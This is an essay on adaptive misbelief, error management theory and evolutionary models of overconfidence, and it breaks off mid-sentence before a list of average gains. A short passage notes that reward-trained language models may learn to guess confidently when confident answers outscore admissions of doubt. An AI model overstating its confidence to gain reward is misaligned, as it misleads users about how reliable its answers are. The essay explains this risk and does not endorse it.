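# Adaptive misbelief and overconfidence in people and in reward-trained AI models

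## What an adaptive misbelief is

An adaptive misbelief is a false belief that natural selection favours because it benefits the believer. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggest that a parent's inflated opinion of their own child may be one. They cite a study in which 86% of parents credited their child with more good qualities than the average child has. Many of those parents were presumably wrong. But a parent who thinks their child is exceptional may put up with more and give more, and a child who gets more care is more likely to survive. If so, parents who overrated their children left more descendants than parents who judged them accurately, and the error spread as a result.

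Biologists and psychologists have proposed several ways in which a false belief could benefit whoever holds it, even though beliefs guide action and accurate ones about food and predators should help an animal do better. A similar question now arises about AI language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train them partly by rewarding good answers, and a confident answer can earn more reward than an honest admission of doubt.

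McKay and Dennett deliberately keep their definitions loose. They define a belief as a state in which an organism takes something to be the case, and a misbelief as a belief that is at least partly false. This includes exaggerations, so a parent who thinks a merely bright child is a genius holds a misbelief.

### Malfunctions, tolerated limits and design features

A false belief can be a malfunction, a tolerated limit of a working system, or a design feature. McKay and Dennett explain the difference with manufactured objects, because the maker's intentions determine which of the three applies.

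They imagine an expensive watch, the "Bolex", whose warranty allows it to lose a second a day, and a cheap one, the "Schmasio", whose warranty allows a minute. A Bolex that loses ten seconds a day is faulty. A Schmasio that loses a minute a day is working as its maker intended, although it keeps much worse time than the faulty Bolex. A watch malfunctions when it fails to do what its maker built it to do, regardless of the size of its error.

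Rounding error in a pocket calculator is an example of a tolerated limit. If you divide 10 by 3 and then multiply by 3, the display may read 9.999999. The calculator isn't broken; its designers knew about the error and accepted it.

Design features are harder to illustrate. A DVD player sold in North America will not play European discs because the manufacturer deliberately restricted it, although this looks like a defect to the buyer. But the restriction does not give the owner false information. To model an adaptive misbelief, a device would have to misinform its user by design, in a way that benefits the user. McKay and Dennett could not find a real device that fits. The car mirror that makes vehicles look further away than they are comes close, but the driver benefits from the wide view, and the distortion is only a side effect. So they imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes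 ahead during the night to give its owner a little extra time in the morning.

The clock's owner will catch on, and false beliefs face a similar problem. McKay and Dennett point out that people who put on lenses that invert or distort their view blunder about at first but act almost normally within a few days. The brain tends to correct for a constant false signal. A misbelief has to escape that correction to last, which rules some misbeliefs out.

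Living things have no designer who could tell us what their traits are for, so McKay and Dennett borrow the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function. A trait's proper function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past, whether or not it still has that effect. McKay and Dennett give the example of a patient whose immune system attacks a transplanted heart. On this view the immune system has not malfunctioned, even though the heart would have saved the patient's life. Immune systems evolved to attack foreign matter because doing so kept our ancestors alive, and transplants played no part in that history.

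In *Biofunctions*, Millikan says roughly that a thing has a proper function if it descends, by some kind of copying, from earlier things whose effects helped their line survive in competition with variants. A thing can therefore have a function it is unable to perform, as a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. A normal thing can also fail to perform its function when the conditions its ancestors relied on are missing. Success can even be rare. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though almost none ever do.

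A by-product is a feature that exists only because it comes along with something that selection favoured. The heart pumps blood and also makes a beating sound. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), the philosopher Garson classes the pumping as the heart's function, the sound as a side effect, and cardiac arrest as a malfunction. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, but the redness itself does nothing, according to *Misconception Monday*, a series by the American science-education group NCSE. In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998), Buss, Haselton and colleagues describe all forms of life as consisting of adaptations, by-products and random noise.

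The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the facts of evolution, even if we knew them all, could not separate a function from a by-product that always accompanied it. McKay and Dennett answer that biologists would then have no right to say that eyes are for seeing, which would be a lot to give up. The practical difficulty seems to me worse than the philosophical one.

McKay and Dennett admit they cannot say how tired a person must be before a mistaken belief counts as a malfunction. A by-product can also later acquire its own function.

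Delusions are the clearest malfunctions of belief. Patients with one rare delusion take their own reflection for a stranger, and some come to believe that the stranger is following them. McKay and Dennett describe two such patients, both with a progressive dementia. One had trouble processing faces, and the other no longer understood how mirrors work. Someone who believes a skilled liar, by contrast, may reason perfectly well from bad evidence. The resulting false belief is a tolerated limit, like the bend that a healthy eye sees in a straight stick half under water. An adaptive misbelief would also come from a sound system, but it would exist because of its benefits.

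### The three tests

To qualify as an adaptive misbelief, a false belief must bring a systematic benefit. It must be a real belief, not merely an action policy (a rule for what to do under uncertainty). The benefit must come from the belief itself, not only from the system that produces it.

The philosopher Stephen Stich gives an example that fails the first condition. Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. Had he thought that it left at 8.45, he would have lived. Selection cannot act on this kind of luck, because misremembering flight times does not help people in general. McKay and Dennett also require that the misbelief benefit the believer by leading to more surviving descendants. Comfort alone is therefore not enough, and neither is a benefit that goes only to the person who told the lie.

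Action policies account for a lot of behaviour that looks like false belief. A person about to cross a quiet road looks both ways because looking takes little effort and a collision could kill them, even though, if forced to bet, they would probably bet that the road was clear. An animal may likewise avoid a doubtful berry without having any belief about whether it is poisonous. McKay and Dennett make this their main objection to error management theory, which holds that selection biases judgement towards the less harmful mistake.

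The strictest of the three requirements is that the false belief itself must be beneficial. An oversensitive smoke detector is worth having because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire, but nobody benefits from the false alarms themselves. A detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better. Similarly, a mind with a hopeful bias might do well overall even if each false hope did a little harm. McKay and Dennett allow that some false beliefs may themselves be beneficial, as when an athlete has to believe in winning gold to have any chance of silver. The false belief produces the effort that wins the silver medal, so an accurate forecast would have left the athlete worse off.

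An adaptive misbelief is useful because of the behavior it causes, not because it is false, and this is true even for the athlete. McKay and Dennett quote Millikan on this: "Falseness itself could not be the point." A doting parent who believes their child is exceptional gives just as much care, and the child gains just as much from it, if the belief is true.

So a readiness to form certain beliefs ("my child is special", "I will recover") on too little evidence could evolve, but there is no reason to expect a mental mechanism for producing falsehoods as such. Some of these beliefs will turn out true, and only the false ones are misbeliefs. McKay and Dennett find a parallel in work on adolescents by the psychologist Carol Dweck and colleagues. Students who thought that intelligence can grow worked harder and got better grades than those who thought it fixed. Teaching students that it can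 grow improved their results, and this benefit does not depend on whether that view is correct.

### What McKay and Dennett reject and what they keep

McKay and Dennett turn down nearly every candidate they examine:

- delusions, including comforting ones
- the biased judgements that error management theory describes
- belief in gods who watch and punish
- self-deception as an aid to deceiving others, an idea of the biologist Robert Trivers
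- false faith in a placebo

They keep positive illusions as a candidate for adaptive misbelief. These are unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's control over events or one's future. They also include such views of one's partner and children, and they base much of their case on studies that link positive illusions to better health.

The journal printed replies from other researchers alongside the article, and the replies conflicted. Millikan doubted that even positive illusions qualify. She pointed out that an error can be both common and useful without being common because it is useful. She also asked why selection would make up for weak motivation with a false belief when it could have strengthened the motivation. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that positive illusions might be by-products of two general habits, clinging to existing beliefs and looking harder for flaws in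 unwelcome arguments. Smokers dismiss research on smoking, which could look like a protective illusion about their health, but students treat unwelcome arguments about capital punishment the same way, even though their own well-being is not at stake.

Liddle and Shackelford objected to the whole framing, arguing that selection shapes the mechanisms that produce beliefs and that a belief is only an output. McKay and Dennett agreed that selection is unlikely to act on a single isolated belief, but said people could inherit quite specific biases. They answered Millikan's question about motivation by saying that evolution works with what already exists, so the simpler repair may not have been available. They conceded that nobody can settle this without knowing what disadvantages the alternatives would have had.

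That concession leaves a gap in the case for positive illusions. An adaptive misbelief has to exist because of its benefit, and a study showing that hopeful patients live longer does not by itself show why people are hopeful. Some of the sceptical arguments have the same gap. Haselton and Buss, who defend error management theory, replied that even if selection could have managed without false beliefs, it may not have done so.

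### Calibration and overconfidence

Much of the evidence on positive illusions concerns confidence, which can be judged by its calibration, or how well it matches accuracy. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and is 70% sure of each answer. If 70 are right, the person is well calibrated. If only 55 are right, the person is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A person can be well calibrated without being knowledgeable. Someone who calls 100 coin tosses and gives each call a 50% chance of being right will be about perfectly calibrated, despite having no idea how the coins will land.

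In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) use the example of a ten-question quiz to distinguish three errors called "overconfidence". A student who thinks she got five questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she got the best score in the class when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and having them give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

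These errors can go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but rank themselves too low relative to others. In one experiment, participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their performance and rank themselves too high. Moore and Healy explain both patterns by imperfect information, without appealing to vanity. People are unsure how well they did and even less sure how well others did, so they adjust both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, and they adjust the estimate for others more.

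Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is easy and everyone gets 9. One student feels she got 9, allows for the chance that the feeling is wrong, and guesses 8. She knows less about her classmates, so she guesses 7 for them. She has underestimated her own score and still wrongly believes she beat the class. In McKay and Dennett's terms this is a tolerated limit, an error that sound reasoning produces from limited evidence. A survey in which most people rank themselves above the middle is therefore weak evidence for an adaptive misbelief. Overprecision is more persistent. Changing how researchers ask the question reduces it, but Moore and Healy report that these changes do not turn it into underprecision.

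### How language models come to resemble the products of selection

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the settings to make the text that really came next more probable. In reward training, which follows, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In human-feedback training, the grade comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Work after pretraining now accounts for a growing share of the gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international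 scientific assessment. Reward training resembles natural selection because it also starts from variation and keeps what does well. If confident guesses score better than admissions of doubt, the model will come to guess confidently, even if nobody intended that result.

Whether such a habit could have a proper function depends on how the term is defined. Millikan's definition requires copying, which is hard to find in a single network whose settings shift a little at a time. Garson argues that copying is unnecessary and that trial-and-error learning can create new functions. For example, an infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one will cry that way more often, and the piercing cry then has the function of bringing the father. Critics reply that this account assigns functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach remain after soft ones wear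 away, but nobody thinks that hardness has a function. Garson responds by requiring that the competing things belong to a population. On his view, a model's confident manner could have a function much as the infant's cry does, though the model may only be overstating its confidence, without holding a false belief.

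## When one kind of mistake costs more than the other

An animal that mistakes a stick for a snake wastes a little energy fleeing, but stepping on a snake that it took for a stick may kill it. According to error management theory, selection has shaped minds to make the less harmful mistake, even if that means more mistakes overall. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, used the idea to explain how men and women misread each other's intentions. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, formalized it mathematically and applied it to many biases, from phobias to superstitions.

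When evidence is uncertain, a change that reduces one kind of mistake increases the other. A smoke alarm that responds to fainter smoke misses fewer fires but goes off more often over burnt toast. Which mistake to guard against more depends on which does more harm. Scientists usually consider a false discovery worse than a missed one, so they make their statistical tests strict and accept missing some real effects.

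### How likely the danger has to be

Let C1 be the cost of a false alarm, C2 the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the danger is real. Both costs are measured against what the right choice would have brought, so a lost opportunity counts as a cost too. An animal that acts pays C1 whenever there is no danger, which comes to (1 − p) × C1 on average. An animal that does nothing pays C2 whenever there is danger, or p × C2 on average. Acting is therefore the better choice when

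p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

and, after collecting the terms in p, when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the animal should assume whatever is more likely. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. The two choices are equally good at exactly 1%, and the animal should act at any higher probability.

Suppose an animal hears 100 rustles in the grass, and snakes cause two of them. If it flees every time, it makes 98 mistakes that each do one unit of harm, for a total of 98. If it never flees, it makes only two mistakes, but each does 99 units of harm, for a total of 198.

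The threshold drops quickly at first, to 20% when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and 10% when it is nine times as bad. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) point out that a fairly small difference in how bad the two errors are can therefore produce very lopsided behaviour. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that can either guess or answer "I don't know".

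Haselton and Nettle ask how strong the evidence of a snake must be before an animal should flee. In their example, sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, and failing to notice a snake is up to 50 times as bad as fleeing needlessly. At 50 times, the animal should flee if the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. That chance starts at 10%. A glimpse that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce lowers it only to about 2.2%, so the animal should still flee.

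If missing a snake were no worse than fleeing from a stick, the animal should wait for evidence that favours a snake by more than nine to one. Haselton and Nettle call this a bias against detecting snakes, because they define an unbiased decision as one that follows whichever possibility the evidence favours. McKay and Efferson object that this standard is right only when the two possibilities are equally common beforehand, which they rarely are. An animal that demands strong evidence for something rare may just be taking its rarity into account.

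The theory can also favour doubt. Haselton and Nettle imagine a woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. If being deserted would do her six times as much harm as rejecting a man who would have stayed, she should accept him only when she is at least 86% sure he will stay.

Nettle applied the same reasoning to hope in a 2004 model, where a false alarm is an attempt that fails and a miss is a success lost by not trying. If failing does little harm and succeeding brings a large benefit, people should attempt things that will probably fail. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to be fearful about outside threats and hopeful about their own efforts. They cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident as drivers, but not as passengers.

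### Misread interest and approaching sounds

The theory's best-known case is men's overestimation of women's sexual interest. Haselton and Buss argue that an ancestral man who saw interest where there was none wasted time, while one who overlooked real interest lost a chance to have children. They tested the prediction on 289 undergraduates, who imagined someone they had dated casually but not slept with. Men rated how likely a woman would be to want sex if she did each of 15 things, such as holding hands or giving an expensive present. Women rated how likely they would be to want sex if they did the same things. On a scale from −3 (extremely unlikely) to +3 (extremely likely), the men's ratings averaged 1.02 and the women's 0.13.

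Nobody can measure sexual interest directly, and women may understate their own to protect their reputations. A second questionnaire therefore also included women's ratings of other women, on the assumption that people exaggerate their rivals' promiscuity. If so, women's true interest should lie between their ratings of themselves (−1.69) and of other women (−0.34). Men's ratings of women averaged 0.12, above both. Women rated men's interest in commitment lower than men rated either themselves or other men, as the theory predicts.

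Other results from the same study fit the theory less well. On the first questionnaire, women also overestimated men's desire for sex, though by less than men overestimated women's (women rated it 1.42, while men rated their own 1.10). Haselton and Buss had predicted that men would see less sexual interest in their sisters, who are not potential partners, and men did rate sisters lower than other women (−1.03 against 0.02). But women's ratings fell even further for their brothers, from 1.37 to −0.50, which the theory had not predicted. The result for sisters is therefore weak evidence of an adjustment specific to men.

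The basic difference between men's and women's ratings has replicated well. In 1982, the psychologist Antonia Abbey found it by having pairs of strangers talk while a hidden man and woman watched. Other researchers have since found it with photographs, videos and written scenarios. In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, Perilloux, Easton and Buss (2012) had students meet several partners in turn, which gives a more reliable measure than a single conversation, and men again overestimated women's interest.

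Men's overestimation of women's interest is better established than the evolutionary explanation for it. *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, a study from the College of William & Mary, found that men overestimated women's romantic interest only in some of the pairs it examined. People's own level of interest strongly predicted how badly they misjudged the other person's. That fits a rival explanation, that people assume others feel as they do. If men are on average more interested in sex than women are, this assumption would lead them to overestimate women's interest without any bias that evolved for the purpose.

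The psychologist John Neuhoff and colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables and asked people to judge the sounds. Listeners thought that sounds getting louder were moving faster than matched sounds getting quieter, and that they were closer when the distance was the same. Neuhoff's explanation is that it is safer to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late. According to Haselton and Nettle, the group found this effect repeatedly in a series of experiments.

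These experiments are better evidence about belief than the dating studies' cost argument alone, because the listeners were reporting what they heard and had nothing to avoid. Haselton and Nettle describe a similar result with fear. People who saw pictures and received electric shocks overestimated how often the shocks came with pictures of snakes and spiders, but not with pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets.

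### Accurate beliefs with a cautious rule

The formula for the threshold uses the true probability of danger. If an animal knows there is a 2% chance of a snake and flees because a bite would be so harmful, it is acting correctly on an accurate belief. So the theory explains why animals behave cautiously, but it does not yet explain why they would believe anything false.

McKay and Dennett describe a pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing, even when the pedestrian would bet that the road is clear. Looking doesn't reveal much about what the pedestrian believes, because missing a car is far worse than looking needlessly. If the pedestrian had to bet their life on whether the road was clear, either mistake would be fatal, so their choice would show which possibility they thought more likely.

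McKay and Efferson give a more extreme example of the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose approaching a woman is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 1%, and 2% of women would welcome the approach. If he knows these figures exactly, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will turn him down. He would look deluded about his charm even though all his beliefs about it were true.

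Several different beliefs could lead to the same behaviour. A man might approach more women because he thinks he is more likely to succeed, because he thinks rejection matters less, or because he thinks he is in a setting where rejection hardly matters. Someone who only watched him could not tell which of these he believed.

Part of the trouble is that Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, everyone who stops to check an empty road could count as believing that a car is coming. In one of their own examples, people watched an experimenter fill two bottles from the same box of sugar, then preferred the bottle labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". The definition could count them as believing that the second bottle contained poison, though they presumably did not think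 so.

The theory's wide reach is also a problem here, because reasoning that works for bacteria cannot by itself show that people evolved to hold false beliefs. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) discuss a model of superstition by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, in which animals respond to false signs of a predator because the occasional correct response is so valuable. The model makes no assumptions about what animals think, so it applies even to bacteria, which Johnson and colleagues see as a strength.

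A false belief can also be less flexible than a cautious rule. Suppose two animals hear a rustle that has a 2% chance of being a predator. One estimates that chance correctly and weighs it against the harm of each mistake. The other puts it at 60% and acts on whichever possibility it thinks likelier. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, fleeing is worthwhile when the chance of a predator is above 1%, so both animals flee. If food then becomes scarce and fleeing means abandoning a meal, the harm from a false alarm might rise to 11, which raises the threshold to 10%. The first animal now stays and eats, but the second still flees unless hunger happens to lower its estimate of the danger.

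McKay and Efferson also argue that the best design for responding to approaching sounds would estimate the arrival time correctly and then get ready early. Neuhoff's listeners seem to misjudge the sounds themselves, but the harm from being late does not explain why selection produced a biased estimate when it could have produced an accurate one and an earlier response.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish biases in thinking from biases in outcomes. They argue that a biased outcome is always worse than the best available, but that a bias in thinking can be part of the best solution. To explain a bias in thinking, researchers have to study the mechanisms that produce behaviour and the limits those mechanisms impose.

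The two are difficult to separate in an experiment. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources in a computer task, predicting after each hit or miss what would come next. Every correct prediction earned the same amount, so unequal costs could not explain a preference for either answer. People predicted streaks although the sequence was as random as coin tosses, and they did not learn otherwise. This suggests a false belief but does not establish one because, as McKay and Efferson note, no strategy can beat any other at predicting coin tosses. Someone who knew the sequence was random could have predicted streaks and lost nothing. In a better test, people with false beliefs would choose differently from people with accurate ones.

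Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, combined a model with an experiment. When one error cost more than the other, participants made the less costly error more often to avoid the costlier one, as people with accurate beliefs would. The experimenters also used a cue meant to trigger a tendency to see hidden agents, one of the biases that error management theorists propose, but the cue had no detectable effect on participants' choices.

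### Why selection might still produce a false belief

Defenders of the theory reply that brains may not have been able to use accurate probabilities. Johnson and colleagues, who include Haselton, point out that brains cannot keep track of every relevant probability and potential harm, and that calculating with them takes effort and introduces mistakes of its own. A biased belief might have needed fewer resources to develop or maintain, been quicker to use in an emergency, or been easier to evolve from existing traits. McKay and Dennett allow that something like this may have happened with belief in watchful gods. If people already tended to see minds behind events, that tendency could have evolved to discourage cheating without requiring a new mechanism.

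Selection may also have been unable to reach a better design, because it works through small changes, each of which has to do at least as well as what came before. Suppose an animal flees whenever it thinks danger is more likely than not. A single mutation might make it more fearful, while a separate mechanism for weighing the harm from each kind of mistake might need several mutations that are harmful until all of them are present. Selection would then favour the exaggerated fear, even though the separate mechanism would work better once complete.

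McKay and Efferson accept this reasoning. If a listener can't estimate arrival times accurately, estimates that are usually too early are better than ones that are usually too late. Johnson and colleagues cite a model by Bouskila and Blumstein in which animals that overestimate the risk of predators are less likely to die than animals that judge it without bias.

Evidence of a particular limit in a particular case is missing. McKay and Efferson suggest that accurate reasoning may need too much brain tissue, or that a general-purpose mind may have to do some tasks badly in order to do others well. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychology, whose supporters usually describe the mind as a collection of specialised parts. If those parts work independently, selection should be able to improve one without making another worse. Until someone identifies the limit, the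 replies show how a false belief could have evolved, but the cautious rule remains the simpler explanation for most of the behaviour.

Even a bias that evolved in this way might not produce adaptive misbeliefs, because the false belief itself has to benefit its holder. The animal that flees from all 100 rustles benefits only the two times there is a snake, and it wastes energy on the 98 false alarms. The physician Randolph Nesse, who named this the smoke detector principle, makes a similar point about coughs and allergic reactions. Doctors can often suppress them with drugs and do little harm, which suggests that many of them were not protecting the patient.

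Suppose an animal sees 100 snake-like shapes, of which two are snakes and 98 are sticks. If it believes "that is a snake" every time and runs, the belief helps it only on the two occasions when it is true. If it instead always puts the chance of a snake at 60%, its estimate is too high even when the snake is real, and that mistake may save its life. The error itself is useful if the animal has no other way of becoming cautious enough.

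## Overconfidence in contests over a prize

An animal's beliefs don't affect whether a snake bites it, but they may lead a rival for food to back down. In 2011 the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model of contests between two rivals. In the model, players who overrate their own strength can do better than players who judge it accurately if the prize is valuable enough compared with the harm from a fight.

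### How the model works

Two players each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that player gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets it.

Each player relies on two estimates, and both can be wrong. It thinks its own strength is θ + k, where θ (theta) is its true strength and k is a fixed bias. An overconfident player has a k above zero, an accurate player has a k of exactly zero, and an underconfident player has a k below zero. The player also sees its rival's strength with an error that varies from one meeting to the next. It claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger of the two:

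own strength + own bias > rival's strength + error

The values of r and c do not affect this decision. They matter afterwards, because players who gain more leave more offspring, who inherit their bias. Over many generations, the biases that bring the largest gains spread. A bias is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, no rare alternative does better.

### When overconfidence spreads

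Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) explain in *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, that if players could judge each other perfectly, a player should fight if it is stronger and give way if it is weaker. A bias can help only because players misjudge their rivals.

In the simplest version of the model, every player's estimate of its rival is off by the same amount and is as likely to be too high as too low. Johnson and colleagues report that overconfidence evolves in this version when r/c is above 3/2. To see why, suppose that every player overrates itself a little, and one starts to overrate itself slightly more. This changes its behaviour only in meetings where it would otherwise have narrowly decided against claiming the prize.

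Sometimes it was holding back because it had overestimated a rival that was really weaker. If it now claims, it is sure to get the prize. The rival also claims half the time, so the player gains r − c/2 on average. At other times it had underestimated a rival that was really stronger, and was holding back even so. That rival is certain to claim, so the player loses a fight and pays c. When errors are small compared with the differences in strength between players, these two kinds of meeting are about equally common. More overconfidence therefore pays if

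(r − c/2) − c > 0, or r > 3c/2.

Selection increases overconfidence until it is as large as the typical error in judging rivals. Beyond that point, the extra claims to the prize come only from weaker players whose rivals are certain to fight, so each of these claims results in a loss.

The same calculation for an underconfident population gives a lower limit. Becoming a little less underconfident gains r in one kind of meeting and (r − c)/2 in the other, so underconfidence is stable only if the prize is worth less than 1/3 of the cost of a fight. When the prize is worth between 1/3 and 3/2 of that cost, accurate players are not outcompeted. Larger errors narrow that range, because close matches are then much more common than lopsided ones. Van Veelen and Nowak note that the model can also produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident players.

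Johnson and colleagues put the threshold for overconfidence at a ratio of prize value to fighting cost of 0.7 when the errors vary continuously instead of taking just two values. At that ratio, a fight costs even the winner more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence can still help because some rivals back down and leave the prize to whoever claims it.

### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 30 and a fight costs 10, so r = 3c. If the rival is sure to claim, a player with probability p of winning can expect

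30p − 10

from claiming too. This is positive whenever p is above one third. A player with a 40% chance of winning should therefore claim, for an average gain of 2. But under Johnson and Fowler's rule it won't, because it thinks it is probably the weaker player. If it overrates itself enough to put its chances above 50%, it claims, and it is better off for being wrong.

A player can also be too overconfident. If it has a 25% chance of winning but thinks it has a 55% chance, it will claim the prize and lose 2.5 on average against a rival that always claims. If the rival claims only half the time, whatever its strength, the same player takes the prize unopposed in half of its meetings and gains 13.75 on average.

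At lower prizes, overconfidence helps only because some rivals back down. With a prize of 15, a claim against a rival who is sure to fight pays only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. Against such a rival, a player who claims at 50% is already too bold and would do better to underrate itself. Yet this is the prize at which overconfidence starts to spread in the two-error version of the model, because enough rivals leave the prize unclaimed.

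### Is the false belief needed?

A player that claimed the prize whenever its chance of winning exceeded c/r would not need to overrate itself. With r = 3c and a rival who is sure to fight, it would claim at any chance above one third, even if it knew exactly how strong it was. Johnson and Fowler's players have to overrate themselves because the model lets them claim only when they think they are stronger. The earlier objection about cautious rules therefore applies to bold ones too.

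Van Veelen and Nowak described the same two possibilities. A brain could combine a simple rule with an inflated estimate of its own strength, or it could estimate its strength accurately and take on opponents who seem slightly stronger. They left the question of which describes people better to future research. Marshall and colleagues judged that explanations based on overestimating success in conflicts were still "lacking in crucial regards".

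Johnson and colleagues reply that a biased player does equally well with much less information. They say it acts the same way as a fully informed rational player who adds a particular allowance for risk to every decision. The biased player only has to compare two strengths, because selection has already built the typical gains and losses into its bias.

That is a real saving, but a fixed bias, like an exaggerated fear of predators, doesn't adjust when the stakes change. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that animals do adjust. Small birds take more risks when feeding as the day ends, because they need enough energy to survive the night. Either their bias changes with their needs or they weigh the stakes, and if they can weigh the stakes, the simple rule no longer describes them well.

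It is also unclear how hard the better rule would be for a brain to use. Castellano (2015), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, contrasts models that assume a rule and look for the best bias with models that work out the best rule first, and applies the second approach to how females choose mates. When females judge males with a lot of error, the best calculation is close to a simple one, in which a female estimates how far a male is above average and weights that estimate by its reliability. A contest is a different problem because the rival is also deciding, but the result suggests that a rule can be simple without relying on a false belief.

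### Players who weigh costs and benefits

Two later models drop the rule that a player claims only if it thinks it is stronger. In one of them, from Ramírez and Marshall's *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs* (2015), one player owns the prize and another challenges for it, so the prize never goes unclaimed. The owner fights if it estimates its chance of winning at more than c/r, the cost of a fight divided by the value of the prize. Against challengers who always attack, the owner does best with no bias when the prize is worth exactly twice the cost of a fight. It does best by overrating itself when the prize is worth between one and two times the cost, and by underrating itself when the prize is worth more than twice the cost. At r = 3c, the owner therefore does best by underrating itself, the opposite of Johnson and Fowler's result.

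The reversal comes from how the owner estimates its chances of winning. In the model's formulas, the estimate rises and falls exactly with the true difference in strength, so an unbiased owner whose estimate is below 50% is always the weaker player and always loses. At r = 3c, the owner still fights under the rule whenever its estimate is above one third, and underrating itself keeps it out of fights it would lose. An owner that knew how reliable its estimates were would fight only when they were above 50%. Ramírez and Marshall call their rule rational, but here too the bias corrects a flaw in it.

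Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, give a better answer to the objection. Their players are all equally strong and do whatever is best given their beliefs. Suppose the prize is worth 30 and a fight costs 20. An even chance of winning is worth 15, so an accurate player would lose 5 on average by fighting someone who is sure to fight. A player that believes its chance of winning is above two thirds expects to gain from any fight, so it always fights. An accurate rival that can see how confident this player is gives way.

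When two of these very confident players meet, each loses 5 on average, so they never take over completely. With these numbers, they settle at between 75% and 86% of the population. Gannon and Zhang prove that they always make up more than half, as long as the damage from a fight is between half the prize's value and its full value.

The false belief now helps by changing what the rival does, so the rival has to be able to see the player's confidence. Gannon and Zhang find that when confidence is hidden, accurate players earn as much as overconfident ones by fighting some of the time and holding back the rest. The rival gives way because it expects a fight, not because it thinks the other player is stronger. A quick temper or a reputation for never backing down could therefore have the same effect without any false belief.

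Overconfidence may also spread when selection rewards only the very top performers. Van Veelen and Nowak give the example of gamblers who think they are good at roulette. They lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be people who played a lot. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated states that fought each other for territory, and overconfident states consistently came to predominate. In one typical run, states with the winning strategy overestimated their own resources about fourfold. Moderately overconfident states did best, and extremely overconfident ones did badly.

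### Bluffing

A player can also exaggerate its strength to others while knowing the truth. Ramírez and Marshall added this to their model by giving each player two biases, one in how strong it thinks it is and one in how strong it appears. The model penalizes exaggerated displays, such as a frog inflating itself to look bigger. It also penalizes any gap between the two biases, to represent the effort of lying knowingly.

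When knowingly lying carried a penalty, the two biases generally moved closer together as the prize became more valuable and rivals became harder to judge. When the prize was valuable enough, players deceived themselves about as much as they deceived others. Their biases about themselves also grew larger than in simulations without bluffing. But Ramírez and Marshall assumed that it is harder to lie than to be sincerely mistaken, so the simulations can't test that claim. Their comparisons also measure only the size of players' biases about themselves, not whether players overrated or underrated themselves.

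In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let both traits evolve among players in a network and penalized bluffs that rivals uncovered. Bluffing tended to reach a higher level than overconfidence but withstood punishment less well. Players who really were strong could be both overconfident and good at bluffing.

### When winning takes effort

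In all these models, strength decides who wins a fight. In many human contests, such as elections, lawsuits and races for a patent, the result depends on how hard each side tries. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies a standard model of such contests, where a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. An overconfident player thinks its effort counts for more than it does.

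Suppose two equally able players compete for a prize of 100. If both see themselves accurately, each spends 25 on effort and gains 25 on average. Now suppose one of them thinks its effort counts three times as much as it really does. That player spends only about 20.5, while its accurate rival spends 24.8. The overconfident player believes it has a 71% chance of winning, but its real chance is 45%.

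The overconfident player puts in less effort because it thinks it is well ahead, and its rival can then put in slightly less too. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that when two equally able players both overrate themselves, the more overconfident one always tries less and is more likely to lose. A more able player can lose its advantage this way if it is overconfident enough.

Losing more often is not the same as gaining less, though, because effort is costly. With the same threefold error, the average gains come out as follows:

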